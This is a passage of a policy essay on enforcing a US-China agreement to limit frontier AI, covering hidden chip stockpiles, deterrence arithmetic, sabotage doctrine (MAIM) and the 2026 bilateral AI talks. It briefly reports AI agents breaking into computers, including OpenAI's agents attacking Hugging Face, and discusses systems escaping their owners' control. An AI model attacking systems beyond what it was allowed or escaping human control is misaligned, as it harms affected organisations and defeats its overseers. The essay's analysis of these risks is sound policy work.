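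Half a million chips is a realistic number for a covert project. Epoch AI's central estimate of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is higher, and equals about a third of the country's compute. But those chips went to many separate buyers, and a covert project would have to gather them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the country's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, so hiding 500,000 today would deprive Chinese companies of nearly a fifth of their chips, though the loss would probably be easier to bear by 2029.

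At 40 per cent of peak speed, 500,000 H100s perform about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP a day. They could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in six days, and one as large as the biggest runs of mid-2026 in about five months. The project would be small only compared with what everyone else had by 2029. If today's frontier models were already dangerous enough to justify a ban, half a million hidden chips would be far too many to tolerate.

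The group worries about a more capable system, one at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all intellectual work. It gives the covert project about a 10 per cent chance of building such a system undetected before 2040. Alexander similarly reports that the hidden chips would take more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. Progress would be slow mainly because the project would have too little compute for experiments. It could try to save effort by using lawful companies' capable models, but those companies would monitor how customers used them.

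The group also expects detection to improve. By 2040 in the scenario, reliable lie detectors, which don't exist yet, and better ways of checking data centres have made both governments confident that no covert project exists. The group thinks someone would very probably find a project of this size even without that technology, but it is less sure.

The 10 per cent figure is a best guess that depends on competent enforcement. Team members had different intuitions about covert projects while they were writing, and they say further work could improve the analysis considerably. They put the chance that the whole agreement collapses or seriously weakens by 2040 at about 50 per cent, so by their estimates a secret project is not the main threat to Plan A. Alexander points out that the Iran nuclear agreement lasted barely two years, and that New START was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026.

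### Why a small project might catch up

The group's estimate relies on the hidden project having much less compute than everyone else and no way to make up for it. The most obvious way to make up for it would be to use better methods. Plan A would require companies to publish their research so that nobody could conceal a dangerous breakthrough, but a covert team could read the same papers. The group would therefore restrict research into better algorithms and let lawful AI improve mainly by adding chips, which a covert team couldn't get from published research.

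Several commenters on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubt that this would work. One objects that newly published methods could make existing open-weight models dangerous. Another doubts that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two, and imagines an Indian company that publishes a vague paper about making its model more pleasant to use. The method also makes the model more capable, and competitors copy it before American officials can establish what it does. Nobody wants a diplomatic crisis over a small improvement to a chatbot, so the method stays in use.

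One commenter suggests keeping important results secret from all but vetted researchers, with Chinese officials permanently present in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. This would keep the results from smaller groups, but not from the two states most able to run a covert project. If the researchers found a way to build superintelligence with very few chips, both governments would know about it, and each could use it without the other noticing.

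An extremely efficient method would make most of the group's calculations irrelevant. By one rough estimate, the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is close to the peak speed of a single H100. If researchers learned to use chips as efficiently as a brain, half a million H100s could support half a million human-level minds. The group replies that people have long tried to build brain-like AI without success, and that sudden leaps using far less compute than frontier projects use are rare. This argument is reasonable for human researchers but weaker if capable AI systems do the research.

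How advanced AI is when the agreement begins also matters. If frontier developers can almost automate AI research when they stop, a covert team that has copied their work starts close to automating it too. Plan A begins about a year before AI systems can take over the programming work at AI companies. The group thinks covert projects would be much more worrying if the agreement started after that point, and less worrying if it started well before.

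A pause makes it easier for a covert project to catch up because the leading models stop improving. Suppose a hidden project has a thirtieth of the compute that the leading company had when the pause began. If efficiency triples every year, the project could match the company's old models after 3.1 years (ln 30 / ln 3). If restrictions on research cut the yearly gain to 1.5 times, it would take 8.4 years. The calculation assumes that the covert team benefits fully from each year's progress.

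Plan A partly avoids this problem by letting lawful development continue into the mid-2030s under a shared limit. Development then pauses at about the level of the best human experts, and a hidden project can start to gain on lawful projects. A longer or earlier pause would give the hidden project more time. The group described a scenario of this kind in reply to a commenter who preferred to dismantle the chip industry. In that scenario, a covert project has 100,000 chips, and its methods become 10 to 100 times as efficient during the 2030s. By 2040 it is a few years from automating AI research, while other countries are still negotiating over how to restart.

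The commenter thought such a project would still achieve less in a world without a chip industry. A very capable model might invent new weapons, but its owner would have to build factories and more computers before using those weapons on a large scale, and other governments would notice the construction. Under Plan A, the owner could take over large data centres and robot factories that already existed. The commenter also expected most of the hidden chips to fail after about five years, with no new ones to replace them.

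### When cheating is worth the risk

A government that is considering a covert project has to weigh what it could gain against the chance of getting caught. In the simplest version of this choice, cheating does not pay if:

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *G*

Here *p* is the chance that others detect the project in time, *L* is what the government loses if they do, and *G* is what it gains if they don't. Rearranging gives the chance of detection that is needed for deterrence:

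*p* > *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*)

| Gain from cheating, compared with the loss if caught | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| A tenth as large | 9 per cent |
| Equal | 50 per cent |
| Twice as large | 67 per cent |
| Ten times as large | 91 per cent |
| A hundred times as large | 99 per cent |

Koonin expects states to defect because AI would bring them great power (*G* is large) and a hidden project would leave few traces (*p* is small). If a government believes that the first superintelligence will let it dominate the world permanently, it might value success at a hundred times any likely punishment. Deterring it would then require about a 99 per cent chance of detection, which no existing or proposed verification system could ensure, so Koonin is right on those assumptions.

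However, the formula treats every undetected project as a success, and many would fail. Suppose that a covert project has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding undetected, as the AI Futures Project estimates, and a 70 per cent chance of being discovered. The second figure is one commenter's minimum guess for a world that has dismantled its chip industry. In the remaining 20 per cent of cases, the project fails undetected. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the gain from success is more than seven times the loss from discovery. Both probabilities are guesses, and they describe different scenarios, but the example shows that a government considering cheating would need confidence in its researchers as well as in its ability to keep the project secret.

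Slow projects are also easier to deter, because investigators have more chances to find them. If the years are independent, investigators need about a 21 per cent chance of detection each year to have a 91 per cent chance over ten years. To have the same chance over three years, they need about 55 per cent each year. Controls that slow a covert project by depriving it of chips can therefore strengthen deterrence even when they don't prevent it from starting.

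A violator's loss depends on whether other governments carry out their threats. If a government expects them to punish a detected violation only half the time, its expected loss from being caught is half as large. If the gain equals the full punishment, the chance of detection needed to deter a violation then rises from 50 to 67 per cent. Countries that depend on trade with the violator may look for reasons to doubt the evidence, and the violator will know this in advance.

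People disagree about whether fear of AI would stop governments from secretly breaking an agreement to limit it. One commenter on *AI 2040* argued that if the United States and China were frightened enough to sign such an agreement, neither would want to build the forbidden system in secret. The group replied that each could still gain power by going slightly beyond the agreed limit. More fear would lead them to agree on a lower limit, but they would still be tempted to exceed it.

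The reply is convincing for systems that are risky but probably controllable. It is less convincing for a system that a government expects to escape its control, because building it would be a disaster for that government even if the project were never detected. Koonin's prediction therefore depends partly on what leaders believe about the technology. A government that thinks superintelligence is dangerous only in its rival's hands has the strongest motive to cheat.

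### Responses to a violation

Detection deters covert projects only if it has consequences. The mildest response is to ask for an explanation and, if it is unconvincing, to demand an inspection. A refusal would be some evidence of a covert project, though a government might also refuse to protect unrelated military secrets at the site.

Sanctions come next, and the most direct would stop chip deliveries. The parties could do this quickly if they jointly controlled the factories. The embargo would hurt the violator's ordinary companies at once, but a covert project that already had its chips could continue until they wore out. Sanctions therefore suit a violation discovered years before the project could succeed, and would be of little use if it were a few months from finishing.

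The superintelligence treaty drafted at MIRI provides for stronger measures. Its drafters expect some chips and some forbidden research to escape monitoring, though not enough for a serious attempt at superintelligence. If inspectors or intelligence agencies find a violation, the treaty allows responses ranging from sanctions to destroying AI infrastructure. The drafters accept the risks of such responses because they think a superintelligence built too early might kill everyone. Someone who expects less harm would find it hard to justify bombing another country's data centre.

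Plan A tries to make destruction less dangerous by preparing for it. Each side's new data centres would have switches that let the rival disable them, or would be built in third countries, where the rival could destroy them without attacking its opponent's homeland. The United States might build in Mongolia, for example, and China in Canada. If either government openly abandoned the agreement, it would lose the computers it had added since signing. These measures would not cover a hidden site. They also require governments to spend enormous sums on equipment an adversary can switch off.

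The other parties could also respond by lifting their own limits. With hundreds of times as much compute as the covert project, they could probably overtake it unless it was already close to its goal. But this would restart the race they signed the agreement to prevent, with more chips in the world than before. Some critics of Plan A consider these chips the plan's greatest danger, because developers could redirect them to a race almost immediately if the agreement failed.

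Before governments respond, they have to agree that a violation took place. Missing chips may indicate a covert project or just bad bookkeeping. Epoch AI's mistake over Oracle's chips, described earlier, created an apparent surplus of about a million H100-equivalents, twice the size of the hidden project in *AI 2040*. Official registries should be more accurate than estimates from company revenues, but officials would still have to decide how large a discrepancy to tolerate, often under political pressure to reach a particular answer.

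### Deterrence through sabotage

Rival states don't need a treaty to threaten to stop a project. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, argued that such a threat already exists. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, if one state seems about to gain overwhelming power through AI, others will sabotage its project rather than wait to see how it uses that power. The rivals might begin with covert cyberattacks that corrupt a training run and, if those failed, bomb the data centre.

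MAIM is meant to restrain powerful states, which have expensive facilities to lose. To keep dangerous AI from terrorists, *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes controls like those on materials for nuclear and chemical weapons. Governments would track advanced chips, stop smuggling and protect model weights from theft. The proposal therefore still needs many of the tools of compute governance.

MAIM's main weakness is that a state can sabotage only what it knows about. Rivals can find a campus the size of Colossus 2, but they may be unable to tell how capable its newest model is, or whether a new method has just removed most of the need for such a large site. A covert project is harder still to deter, because rivals must first discover it. MAIM therefore puts the most pressure on large, visible projects and gives a state that fears sabotage a reason to build smaller sites and hide them.

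It is also unclear when to attack. AI capabilities improve gradually, with no single event comparable to a missile launch, and experts often disagree about what a model can do even after its release. A state that strikes early may destroy an ordinary commercial project, but one that waits for certainty may act too late. Bombing a data centre might not end the project, because its owner can keep copies of the weights elsewhere. The attack would still deprive the owner of the chips needed to run many copies or train a successor.

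False alarms are a serious danger because covert projects are probably rare. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a particular country has one. Intelligence agencies then find evidence that would turn up in 90 per cent of cases if the project existed and in 10 per cent if it did not. The chance that the project exists rises to only 32 per cent. A rival that attacked whenever it saw such evidence would attack an innocent country about two times in three. These numbers are invented, but the invasion of Iraq in 2003 shows that governments do go to war over weapons programmes that have already ended.

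Mistakes of this kind also weaken deterrence, since a country that expects punishment either way has less reason to obey. If *q* is the chance that others punish a country that has kept the rules, the condition becomes:

(*p* − *q*) × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *G*

If the gain from cheating equals the loss from being punished, a 30 per cent chance of wrongful punishment raises the chance of detection needed to deter cheating from 50 to 65 per cent. If guilty and innocent countries were equally likely to be punished, the threat would not deter cheating at all. Inspections can reduce this problem by letting an innocent country clear itself before anyone attacks, so threats of sabotage are probably safer alongside a verification agreement than as a substitute for one.

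### Where talks between the United States and China stand

Any agreement on frontier AI would need both the United States and China, and the two governments have only recently begun formal talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese commerce ministry as saying that the first dialogue took place in September, during trade negotiations in the United States. Later that month President Xi spent three days in Washington, and the two governments announced that the dialogue would continue. They also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

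The American and Chinese public accounts differ in emphasis. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said they would take place by November. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China described a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November. The Chinese foreign ministry said it respected the American wording but continued to write "artificial intelligence".

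Specialists who spoke to the American broadcaster Voice of America for *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the channel to deal with accidents and attacks. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that one government might alert the other when an AI agent breaks into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that accidentally shuts down a hospital.

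Triolo notes that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report such incidents, and then agree on which ones were serious enough to pass on. Warnings could also be delayed because a company may not know that its own systems are responsible, as OpenAI did not at first after its agents attacked Hugging Face. But the channel could also help prevent false alarms, since a government with suspicious evidence could ask the other about it before retaliating.

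In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the US and China were setting up the channel and expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Russian state agency Sputnik reported his remarks on 11 November in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department issued its new rule on chips in overseas data centres.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, they agreed that neither side would launch a major military operation without human involvement. Bessent said the agreement did not affect the two countries' competition, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*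 (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency as reporting that Xi called for both countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the meeting includes the military understanding.

None of these arrangements limits the training of AI models or lets either country inspect the other's data centres. Harack and colleagues conclude that states could verify many kinds of AI agreement without speculative new technology, and some with existing hardware, so the lack of an agreement is partly a political choice. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship can support. China is close enough to the American frontier to believe it can catch up,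 so it is reluctant to accept a limit that would preserve the American lead.

Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the round of talks due in November had taken place.
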